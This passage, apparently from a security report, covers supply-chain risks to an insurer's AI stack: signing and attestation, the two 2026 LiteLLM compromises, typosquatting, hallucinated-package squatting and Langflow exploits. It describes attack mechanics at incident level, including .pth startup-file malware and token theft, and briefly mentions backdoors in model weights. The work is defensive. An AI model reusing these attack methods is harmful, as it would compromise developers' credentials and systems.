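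An attacker who controls the build service can get a valid attestation for a malicious file, because the service did build it. Cesarano and Monperrus interpret the malicious LiteLLM release this way. Malicious source code also passes verification if it goes through the usual pipeline.

For Answer-8B, an attestation might state that Fernhill's training service produced the weights from a particular script, container and dataset. The insurer would check its signature, confirm that it comes from the service Fernhill normally uses, and compare the hash in it with the one in the insurer's own lock file. If the hashes match, the insurer knows which pipeline Fernhill says produced the model.

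When one of the four checks fails, the cause may be an attack or ordinary disorder:

| Tool | What failure looks like | Harmless explanation | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | A scan finds a component that is missing from the list | A colleague installed a tool and forgot to record it | A malicious package or an intruder installed it |
| Hash | The installer stops because a value differs | The download broke off, or the publisher changed a file at the same address | Someone replaced the file |
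| Signature | It is missing, invalid or from an unexpected identity | The publisher now signs from another account | Someone else altered or released the model |
| Attestation | It names an unexpected service, source or file hash | The publisher moved to a new build service | Someone built the file outside the official process |

If a package's hash does not match the lock file, the team should always stop the installation until it knows the cause, and ask the publisher through a contact it already had. Pasting the new hash into the lock file would clear the error, but it would also approve the change that the check caught.

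### Why trained files are harder to verify

With ordinary software, a buyer can also rebuild the program from its source code. If the result is identical to the published file, the publisher cannot have added anything that is absent from the source. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that Debian, a large Linux distribution, has made more than 96% of its packages reproducible in this way, according to its own tests.

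Training a model a second time normally gives different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split up their work in an order that varies from run to run, and the small rounding differences compound over millions of training steps.

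Cesarano and Monperrus call the result the verifiability gap. If an attacker broke into Fernhill's training machines and planted a backdoor, the weights would still carry a valid attestation. A customer who repeated the training on clean machines couldn't detect the attack by comparing hashes, because the hashes would differ even without one. The customer therefore has to trust whoever signed the attestation. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using ordinary hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished file, so that only the training step requires trust.

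The repeatable steps are difficult too. Most people who run open-weight models on their own computers use a quantized copy, in which someone, often a third party, has stored the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies in August 2026. None recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit, partly because the file format has no field for the compiler and machine settings that affect the result. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to three quarters of the repositories.

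Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. The publisher's descriptions alone were not enough to rebuild any of the four 4-bit files. After they added a compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched on an ordinary PC processor. The compiler setting that makes different machines produce the same output had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested. Publishers could therefore easily provide the small amount of missing information. The calibration statistics must also come from the publisher, because when Liu and Tsai recalculated them for one model from the same text, the slight differences changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights.

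A dishonest converter can sign a tampered copy, so a signature on the quantized copy does not rule out tampering by the converter. The insurer can avoid this problem by downloading Fernhill's signed original and quantizing it itself. It then no longer has to trust the converter, though a backdoor in the original may well survive quantization.

### Versions, silent failures and ancestry

Cesarano and Monperrus describe three more gaps, which affect a system after its parts have passed inspection. The versioning gap arises because parts of an AI system depend on each other in ways that no package manager tracks. For example, the contractor's adapter is tied to its base model, and the insurer's document index works only with the model that turned the passages into numbers. If someone updates that model without rebuilding the index, the installer reports no conflict. Cesarano and Monperrus propose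 a lock file for the whole assembly, which would list the models, adapters, indexes and prompts that belong together. The insurer can write a simple one today for the parts it holds, but it cannot pin a hosted model that the provider can replace.

Such mistakes are hard to observe because they rarely cause an error message. The assistant with the outdated index would still answer promptly, but with less relevant passages from the policy. If the team had also edited the prompt and tightened a filter in the same two weeks, it would struggle to tell which change had made the answers worse. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filters that produced it, and watching for shifts in the answers over time.

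Traceability means being able to find everything that went into a model and everything that others have made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them all. Existing attestation formats are designed for files that have one parent and are made in repeatable steps, but a merged model can have several parents. Publishers may also have commercial or legal reasons to hide their training data.

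The insurer can keep a complete record of its own fine-tuning, even though it cannot fill in the history that Fernhill leaves out. If the insurer records the hashes of the base model, the training examples and the adapter each time it fine-tunes, it can find every affected version within minutes of learning that one of them was bad.

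## When a trusted package release turns malicious

A valid signature shows that a file came from the right publisher, but attackers can take over the publisher. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, the library that the claims assistant uses as its gateway to hosted models. Both times, people who downloaded the latest version from the official source, using the correct package name, received a program that stole their passwords and keys.

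### How a package gets to run code

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and a program named pip usually installs them. pip accepts two formats, source distributions and wheels. A source distribution contains build instructions, which pip runs during installation with all the permissions of the user who ran it. A wheel is already built, so pip only unpacks it into a folder named site-packages. The insurer can tell pip to accept only wheels, which prevents code from running during installation. This would not have stopped the LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious wheels ran their code later.

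Most code in a wheel does nothing until a program imports the package, but start-up files run whenever Python starts. Python searches site-packages for files ending in .pth and executes any line in them that begins with "import". It also runs a file named sitecustomize.py if it finds one. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the October attack, explains that such a file runs even if nobody ever uses the package that installed it. pip is a Python program, so running it again is enough to trigger the malware.

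| When the code runs | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During installation | pip builds a source distribution | A malicious build script |
| On import | A program loads the package | LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| Whenever Python starts | Any Python program, including pip | LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 |

### How a bad package arrives

The simplest attack is typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a look-alike name such as "litelm" and waits for someone to mistype the real one. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives in new packages, either typosquats or packages that attackers hope to persuade people to install. Users create 700 to 800 new projects a day, and PyPI depends on volunteer researchers to scan them and report the malicious ones.

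A public package can also be installed in place of a private one with the same name. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index, and a stranger registered the same name on PyPI. When pip searches two indexes, it gives neither priority and normally installs the highest version number, so for about five days people who installed the nightly build on Linux could get the stranger's package. It collected files, including SSH keys, and sent them out in DNS queries. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

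Coding models have added another route for malicious packages. A model asked for code to read claim forms may recommend a package that sounds right but doesn't exist. An attacker can ask the same model similar questions, note which made-up names it repeats, and register them. Checking that the package exists is then not enough, so the developer also has to check its history and whether a known project links to it. A coding agent that installs packages by itself may skip those checks.

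Finally, an attacker can hijack a real project. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) was not affected because it calls Mistral's API directly, without installing Mistral's package. Checking a package's name closely can expose a look-alike or an invented name, but not a hijack, because the name, project page and download history are all genuine.

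### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically on GitHub. In late February, a group named TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy. According to Akamai, the group exploited a badly configured workflow, an automated GitHub job. The workflow used a setting that can let a stranger's proposed change trigger a job with access to the project's secrets. PyPI advises projects to avoid this setting. On 19 March, the attackers used the token to put malware into Trivy.

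Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing its version, so it automatically picked up the poisoned scanner. The scanner sent the attackers LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, which meant they could upload releases without touching LiteLLM's source code or its normal release process.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code was in the proxy server file and ran when a program loaded that file. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a start-up file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the malware stole credentials, installed a backdoor and could spread through Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines.

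The start-up file also led to the attack's discovery. It launched the malware by starting a second copy of Python, which read the same start-up file and started a third, and so on. Integrity360 reports that the copies multiplied until they crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch. Willison (2026) recounts that Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, investigated with Claude's help and used an isolated container to confirm that a fresh download contained the malicious file. The discovery would probably have taken longer if the attackers had stopped at version 1.82.7.

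The attackers also tried to suppress the public GitHub discussion of the compromise. According to Integrity360, automated accounts flooded it with spam, and the attackers used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". A team relying on that discussion for warning could have seen it closed and looked no further. Proulx (2026), of Boost Security, adds that the attackers used a hijacked account to expose 70 private repositories within minutes. The repositories belonged to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM.

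LiteLLM could have stopped the attack at two points. If it had pinned Trivy to an exact revision, its builds would have kept running the old, clean scanner. PyPI recommends revision identifiers over movable version labels for this reason. LiteLLM could also have kept the publishing token out of the job that ran the scanner, since scanning doesn't require it. PyPI's Trusted Publishing system, which LiteLLM adopted only after the attack, offers further protection by replacing the permanent token with one that expires quickly.

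A user could have noticed that the PyPI package contained a file, litellm_init.pth, that was not in the source code on GitHub, but hardly anyone compares the two before installing an update. Network logs would have shown traffic to models.litellm.cloud, an address that resembles LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers.

Pinning package versions protected users from the malicious releases even if they never noticed them. LiteLLM says its official Docker image, a ready-made container, was safe because its package versions were pinned. But Willison cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not pin it in a way that would have excluded the malicious versions.

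### How many organisations March affected

Estimates of the damage differ partly because sources disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's notice gives about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI's report gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so it could hardly have blocked the releases after 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are therefore better, and Hnyk's count probably covers only part of the attack.

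PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. During the attack, there were 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, which is 46% of the usual rate.

Download counts do not measure the number of victims, though, because one company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day, and a machine with nothing worth stealing counts as much as one with access to everything. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. Four days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* gave the same number of organisations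 and reported that the stolen data had leaked online.

The figure for organisations is plausible, at roughly one for every 48 downloads. The figure for pipelines is harder to believe if it means pipelines that installed LiteLLM, because it exceeds PyPI's count of downloads. Private mirrors may have distributed extra copies that PyPI did not count, or the estimate may include pipelines whose credentials only appeared in the stolen data. Neither figure measures how many organisations the attackers later broke into. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

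### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases into a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishing and began signing its Docker images. These changes did not stop the second attack, because the attacker took over the accounts that controlled the new release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with LiteLLM's security director Oliver Jensen, describes how the attacker took them over.

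On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to the Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

The Agent Platform needed GitHub access so that its agents could submit proposals. LiteLLM had given it a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, with all the owner's rights. On 10 October an attacker used the May key to enter the platform and took this token. GitHub normally makes owners confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when they use that type of token.

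The attacker then added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect any secrets the automated builds could read. The workflows captured two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of these workflows after the attack. They ran 11 days before the malicious release, so an alert about unfamiliar workflows might have prevented it.

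The release repository was better defended. The attacker proposed a change that would make it build from a malicious repository, but nobody approved the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the release repository's protections and made the change.

LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started release 1.107.0 as one engineer and approved it as another. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published it.

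The malicious release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California), and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The malicious images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who had access to that account.

Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, that the malware ran through Python's start-up files. One of these files was 12 bytes long and only imported the credential-stealing program. That program took SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the tokens of AI tools. If it could reach the database of a LiteLLM proxy server, it also took every model provider's key stored there. On Linux and macOS, a second program repeated the theft every hour and executed any new code the attacker supplied.

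Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. As in March, that number includes repeated installations. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

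Revoking the key in May should have stopped this attack. It failed because the team treated removing the file as most of the job, and apparently nobody checked that the key had stopped working. A token that could only propose changes would also have limited the damage. The rule that two people must approve a release had been relaxed, but even the full rule would have offered little protection because, as Wang points out, the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove it.

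Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key that someone could steal. This would not have prevented the October release, because the official system signed it for the attacker.

A user who checked the signature in October would therefore have found nothing wrong. Comparing the release with its public source code, however, would have revealed several oddities. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) lists three added files that appear nowhere in the project's GitHub code, and a build setting that put them into the package. The code labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub also gave its version as 1.108.0. A program could check for the extra files automatically, and a .pth file in a library that never had one is a good reason to stop an installation. Network logs would have shown traffic to litellm.dev, a domain that the real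 project does not use and that someone registered eight days before the attack.

LiteLLM's official Docker images were safe in March but carried the malware in October. The second attack did not affect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise registry or anyone whose systems stayed on an older version.

### Installing packages with less risk

The insurer can't prevent a break-in at LiteLLM, but it can make sure that bad releases rarely reach its machines and that there is little to steal when one does.

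The insurer's systems should install only from a lock file with hashes. If the insurer instead rebuilt the assistant once a day, at a random time, and always took the newest LiteLLM, it would have had a 7% chance of installing the October release, which was on PyPI for 103 minutes. With hourly rebuilds, it would certainly have installed it. With a lock file, the chance is zero unless someone updates the file during those 103 minutes. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a real lock file, because it records versions without hashes. For containers, the insurer should request an image by its hash, because in October the label "latest" pointed to the malicious image.

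A private mirror is a server inside the company that holds the packages it has approved. If pip can search only the mirror, an attacker can't trick it into installing a public package with the same name as a private one, which is how PyTorch was attacked. But a mirror that automatically copies everything from PyPI will also copy malware, and may keep serving it after PyPI has removed it. PyPI also suggests refusing releases less than a few days old, which would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks.

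Build machines should hold as few secrets as possible. The machine that assembles the claims assistant has to download packages and run tests, but it doesn't need the password to the claims database or the keys to the hosted model. A separate job can publish the finished container, if needed, after all the outside code has finished running. With this setup, the March attack on LiteLLM would probably have failed, because the scanner would have found no publishing token.

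The gateway is harder to protect because it needs the provider's keys to work. The insurer can run it separately, give it keys that no other system uses, and set a spending limit on them. A thief who stole those keys would then get access to one model account instead of the whole cloud.

Limiting outgoing connections makes stolen data harder to send. The gateway only needs to reach the model provider and a few internal systems, so a firewall can block everything else, including litellm.dev and models.litellm.cloud, even before anyone knows those addresses are malicious. Build machines usually need GitHub, and the October malware read its control server's address from a file there. The firewall would have allowed that lookup but blocked the connection to any server not on its list of allowed addresses. The torchtriton package sent its data through DNS, which many firewalls let through, so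 the insurer should also make its machines use a DNS server that it controls and monitors.

Stolen credentials are less useful to an attacker if they expire quickly. A cloud credential that lasts an hour is useless to an attacker who first tries it four hours later. Short lifetimes don't help much while the malware is still running, because it can collect the next credential too. They also don't help against someone who controls the system that issues the credentials, which is how LiteLLM's short-lived publishing tokens failed in October.

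### What to do after a malicious release

Suppose one of the insurer's developers reads on the evening of 21 October that LiteLLM 1.107.0 was malicious. The team should take the following steps.

1. **Establish the exposure window.** The team needs to know when each source offered the bad release and whether any of its systems fetched a copy during that time:

| Release | Source | Available from (UTC) | Blocked or removed |
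|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.7 | PyPI | 24 March, 10:39 | About 13:11, by PyPI's figures |
| 1.82.8 | PyPI | 24 March, 10:52 | About 13:11, by PyPI's figures |
| 1.107.0 | PyPI | 21 October, 11:40 | 13:23 |
| 1.107.0 | GitHub's container registry | 21 October, 11:47 | 13:51 |
| 1.107.0 | Docker Hub | 21 October, 11:47 | 14:20 |

The team should add a generous margin to the reported window, because early reports are often wrong. If it had relied on the 40 minutes in LiteLLM's March notice, it would have missed nearly three quarters of the real window. Snyk puts the March block at about 13:38, later than PyPI does, and LiteLLM tells users to check installations up to 16:00. The team should search build logs, developers' laptops, the private mirror and stored container images for the release, including copies installed as a dependency of another package. An image built during the window can run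 the malicious code weeks after PyPI has removed the release.

2. **Isolate the affected machines.** They should lose their network connection but stay available for investigation. Nobody should start Python on them, not even to check which version of LiteLLM is installed, because that would run the malware again. The team can search the disk for the malicious files with other tools.

3. **Revoke every secret the machines could reach.** This includes passwords in files, keys in the memory of running programs, cloud roles assigned to the machine, and every provider key in the gateway's database. Datadog Security Labs advises treating any machine that installed the March releases as having exposed all its credentials. It is tempting to replace only those that clearly leaked, but the October malware encrypted what it sent, so recorded network traffic can't show which ones those were. The team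 should work from a clean computer and start with the most powerful credentials. After revoking a key, it should try to use the old one and confirm that it fails. LiteLLM would have discovered its mistake in May this way.

4. **Rebuild from a version known to be clean.** For October this was LiteLLM 1.106.2. Installing it over the bad release is not enough, because pip starts Python and Python starts the malware. Park therefore says to delete the malicious files before reinstalling. A fresh machine is safer still, since the backdoor could have installed other programs. New credentials should go only onto rebuilt machines, or the hourly theft would pick them up as well.

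5. **Find out what the attacker did with the secrets.** Cloud logs may show logins from unfamiliar places, new accounts or a sudden rise in the use of expensive models. GitHub logs may show workflows that nobody on the team wrote. Datadog also recommends looking for software left behind on the machines and for unexpected activity in Kubernetes. The search has to cover the weeks after the theft too, because LiteLLM's attacker took the owner's token on 10 October and published nothing until the 21st. If an affected machine could publish packages or containers, the team should compare everything it has released since then with the source code and warn anyone who may have installed a bad copy. PyPI describes attackers using credentials stolen from one project's developers to hijack the next project.

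## Known flaws in libraries and when to update

Holding back new releases for a few days protects the insurer from hijacked packages, but it also delays fixes for accidental flaws. A vulnerable dependency is a package containing an accidental mistake that others can exploit, such as failing to check who sent a request. It does no harm until someone exploits the mistake, whereas a malicious package attacks as soon as its code runs. The usual remedies conflict because a team fixes a vulnerable package by updating it and avoids a malicious release by staying on an older version.

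### From mistake to fix

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a flaw into four stages. A programmer introduces the flaw in some version of a package, someone discovers it, the maintainers release a fixed version, and it is disclosed in a public database, sometimes before the fix is ready.

A disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE number, such as CVE-2026-33017, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, called CVSS, based on how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. The score does not show whether attackers are using the flaw or whether a particular company runs the affected code.

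Liu and colleagues collected 890 known flaws in packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. Half of the flaws had existed for more than 56 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Three packages account for 71% of the flaws, so the difference may reflect those three more than AI software in general. In the typical affected package, 87.5% of all versions had at least one known flaw, so going back to an old version rarely helps. Maintainers had released a fix before disclosure for 69% of the flaws and released one afterwards for another 28%, typically 25 days later. The remaining 3% had no fix.

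Even when a fix exists, the insurer may be unable to install it. Suppose the maintainers of an image library fix a flaw in version 3.0. vLLM, the insurer's inference server, uses that library only through another package, which accepts only versions below 3.0. The installer will reject version 3.0 until that package's maintainers test it and publish a compatible release, and vLLM may then have to be updated to accept that release. If the two projects and the insurer each took 11 days, one after another, the fix would arrive after 33 days.

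Projects in Liu and colleagues' study took a median of 11 days to adopt a fixed version, and the slowest took 502 days. If the packages between the insurer's code and the flawed library already accept the fixed version, the insurer can put that version in its own lock file the same day. Otherwise it can override the packages' version limit and test the result itself, or switch off the feature that uses the flawed code.

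Flaws in popular packages can spread far through such chains. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie et al., 2025) maps the dependencies among 13,486 packages related to language models. More than 1,300 of them depend, directly or indirectly, on transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. A critical flaw reached an average of 142 packages at the second layer of the dependency tree and 238 at the third. These figures count connections, so they show how many projects may need an update but don't measure how many an attacker could break into.

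### How common known flaws are in AI projects

Of the 52 projects that Liu and colleagues studied, 33 had a file listing the package versions they accept. In 25 of those, the file allowed at least one version with a known flaw. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a file that accepts a range of versions counted as vulnerable if any of them was flawed, and an installer normally picks the newest. Of the exact versions listed, 19.8% had a known flaw, and this figure is more reliable because the installer has no choice of version. Pinning a version therefore protects a project from later malicious releases, but it also keeps any flaws in that version until someone updates the pin.

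Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change that addressed a security flaw. The median of 11 days comes from those nine, so it describes only projects that do update. Many of the others may be research code that nobody maintains, which matters little unless a company copies the code into a product.

Developers also report many problems that never get a CVE number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) gathered 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models, then trained a classifier that flagged 312,868 as security-related. Only 320 of these mentioned a CVE number. The 312,868 figure is an estimate, since 13.3% of the flagged posts checked by hand were false alarms.

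The researchers then read 753 of the security discussions and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. About 24% of the discussions raised a problem with dependencies, most often an outdated package with a known flaw. The most common category, at 35%, was software that crashed or became unstable because its components were incompatible. Many people would call that an ordinary bug, so the study's definition of security is broad. But these failures help explain why teams put off updates, since each new version could introduce another incompatibility.

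The usual fixes for bad dependencies were to upgrade, replace or remove the package. These fixes appeared in about 24% of the discussions, while fixes for data problems appeared in fewer than 1%. Developers know more about how to fix a vulnerable package than about how to address most other risks in a model stack.

### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. One of the insurer's developers might use it for a quick prototype of the claims assistant, and would have to give it a key to the hosted model and perhaps a password to the claims database. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, list twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, eleven of them first reported as exploited in 2026. The following three show how outsiders got in:

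- **CVE-2026-33017** let a stranger run code on the server with a single web request. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, explains that a public address for building workflows accepted Python code from the visitor and ran it without isolating it from the rest of the system.
- **CVE-2026-5027** was in the file upload. Langflow trusted the file name that the visitor supplied, so a name containing "../" could place the file outside the upload folder. According to SecurityWeek, attackers without a login could use this to run their own code. The security company Tenable told the maintainers in January, and The Stack reports that they took months to acknowledge the flaw and fix it.
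- **CVE-2026-9198** combined two weaknesses. The security company Field Effect describes how an automatic-login address gave outsiders an administrator's access token, after which they could run commands on the server. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* confirms that default installations were vulnerable, so a developer did not have to misconfigure anything to be at risk.

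Langflow servers are often reachable from the internet because users can share a workflow by publishing a "playground", where visitors can try it without an account or key. Reiter and colleagues at the security company VulnCheck found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers online.

VulnCheck also set up vulnerable servers as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three of the flaws. That number measures attackers' interest, not the number of victims, but the decoys also show what intruders do once inside. One intruder got into a decoy eight days after VulnCheck put it online, installed remote-control software and later ran a program that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. Another got in through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that attackers had already been exploiting for a year, then mined cryptocurrency, turned off the server's audit log, scanned for other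 targets and finally connected to another machine.

A single careless setting can also expose a server to the internet. Nguyen and colleagues cite a discussion about ComfyUI, an image-generation program, in which a developer reported more than 1,000 copies open to the internet. Their owners had turned on an option to accept connections from any address, apparently without knowing what it did.

### Deciding what to fix first

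A scanner that compares the insurer's lock file with a database of flaws may find dozens of matches. The team can sort them with four questions.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the flawed code runs, and they acknowledge that a project can include a package without using its flawed part. The team can check whether the package is in the assistant's running container, then whether the program loads it, and then whether anything calls the flawed function. The last check is easy to get wrong because another package may make the call. If the team can't tell, it should assume that the code runs.

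A server with no public address may still process data from outsiders, which exposes flaws in its libraries. If an insurer's customers upload photos of cracked windscreens, for example, any of them can reach a flaw in the library that opens the photos, even if the library runs on an internal server.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has kept a public catalogue of exploited flaws since 2021. It is reliable but incomplete. CISA had catalogued six of the twelve Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list, a median of 17 days after VulnCheck listed them. CVE-2026-5027 was missing, although it was one of the three flaws behind the 15,000 attacks. A team should therefore check at least one other source before concluding that nobody is exploiting a flaw.

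What an intruder could get next depends on which machine they break into. Breaking into the gateway gives them the keys to the hosted model, while breaking into a test machine with no secrets and no route to other systems gives them very little.

Four imaginary cases show how the answers combine:

| Flaw | Does the code run? | Can outsiders reach it? | Under attack? | What comes next? | Decision |
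|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a function that the assistant never calls | No | No | No | Nothing | Fix at the next regular update |
| In a chart library on the training machine | Yes | No | No | Private training examples | Fix at the next regular update |
| In the library that opens customers' photos | Yes | Yes, with an uploaded photo | No reports yet | Files and keys on the server | Fix the same day, or stop accepting photos until then |
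| CVE-2026-33017 in a public Langflow prototype | Yes | Yes, with one web request | Yes | Model key and database password | Take it offline, look for intruders, then fix |

US federal agencies now have to use a similar method. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets deadlines based on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. According to the text of the directive, *BOD 26-04* (CISA, 2026), the agency publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE number. An insurer can look these up for free and only has to work out whether its own systems are publicly exposed.

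If a flaw gets the worst answer on all four points, an agency must fix it within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. Other flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, according to Paubox, and the least urgent can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date.

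The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns companies against treating them as a standard for everyone. It adds that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has catalogued them. Three days is demanding for an agency with thousands of systems, but an insurer with one exposed server can switch it off in minutes. Inside Privacy notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline under the directive.

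Checking for intruders is as important as meeting the deadline. An update fixes the flaw but does not remove anyone who has already exploited it, and a cryptocurrency miner reported by VulnCheck had been inside for two months before it moved to another machine. CISA tells agencies to save evidence from the computer's memory before they install the fix, because switching the machine off erases that evidence.

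### Whether AI has shortened the time available

Attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017, a critical bug in Langflow, about 20 hours after its disclosure on 17 March, before anyone had published a working attack. They built their own from the public description, according to the security company Sysdig, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. Organisations typically take about 20 days to install a fix.

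Sysdig also cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. That drop is probably exaggerated. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the medians for recent years leave out flaws that attackers haven't exploited yet. For example, one of the Langflow flaws has a CVE number from 2024, but VulnCheck first listed it as exploited in August 2026. The medians also leave out every flaw that nobody has exploited.

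The fall was complete by 2024, so the AI models of 2026 can't have caused it. More recently, the security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to five over the past year, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Either faster attacks or faster cataloguing could explain that result.

CISA says only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a fix and an attack. This is plausible, because a fix shows attackers where the mistake was, and a model can read the changed code in seconds. But Sysdig's account does not establish that the Langflow attackers used AI, and a skilled person could have exploited the flaw quickly without it, because the attack needs only one web request and no password. So it has not been proven that AI discovery has shortened the time available to update in 2026. The insurer should plan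 on having less than a day to update an exposed server, whatever the cause.

### How long to wait before updating

A short wait before installing new releases would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, but it also delays security fixes. If the insurer's packages get ten serious ones a year, an illustrative number, a three-day wait leaves known flaws open for a total of thirty extra days.

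Let *q* be the chance that a new release is malicious and that someone discovers this during the wait, and let *M* be the damage it would do. Let *h* be the chance per day that attackers use the unfixed flaw against the insurer, *L* the damage from that, and *w* the number of days it waits. For small chances, waiting is the better choice if

*q* × *M* > *h* × *w* × *L*

LiteLLM's record gives a rough value for *q*. Counting both attacks, PyPI offered its malicious releases for 255 of the year's 525,600 minutes. Someone who updated at a random moment in 2026 therefore had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting one. If both kinds of break-in do equal damage and the wait is three days, the break-even value of *h* is a third of that, or about 1 in 6,000 per day. The daily chances in this table are illustrative:

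| The unfixed flaw | Daily chance of a break-in | Risk added by waiting three days | Risk avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach it | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.05% | Wait |
| Outsiders can reach it, but an attack is difficult and nobody has reported one | 1 in 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.05% | Wait |
| Outsiders can reach it and attackers are using it | 1 in 50 | 5.9% | 0.05% | Update now |

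The value of *q* could be too high or too low. LiteLLM had an exceptionally bad year, so the chance is lower for most packages, and waiting for their fixes is less worthwhile. The chance is far higher for a system that automatically installs every release within minutes, so such a system gains more from a delay. None of this changes the decision in the last row, because *q* would have to be more than a hundred times higher to do so.

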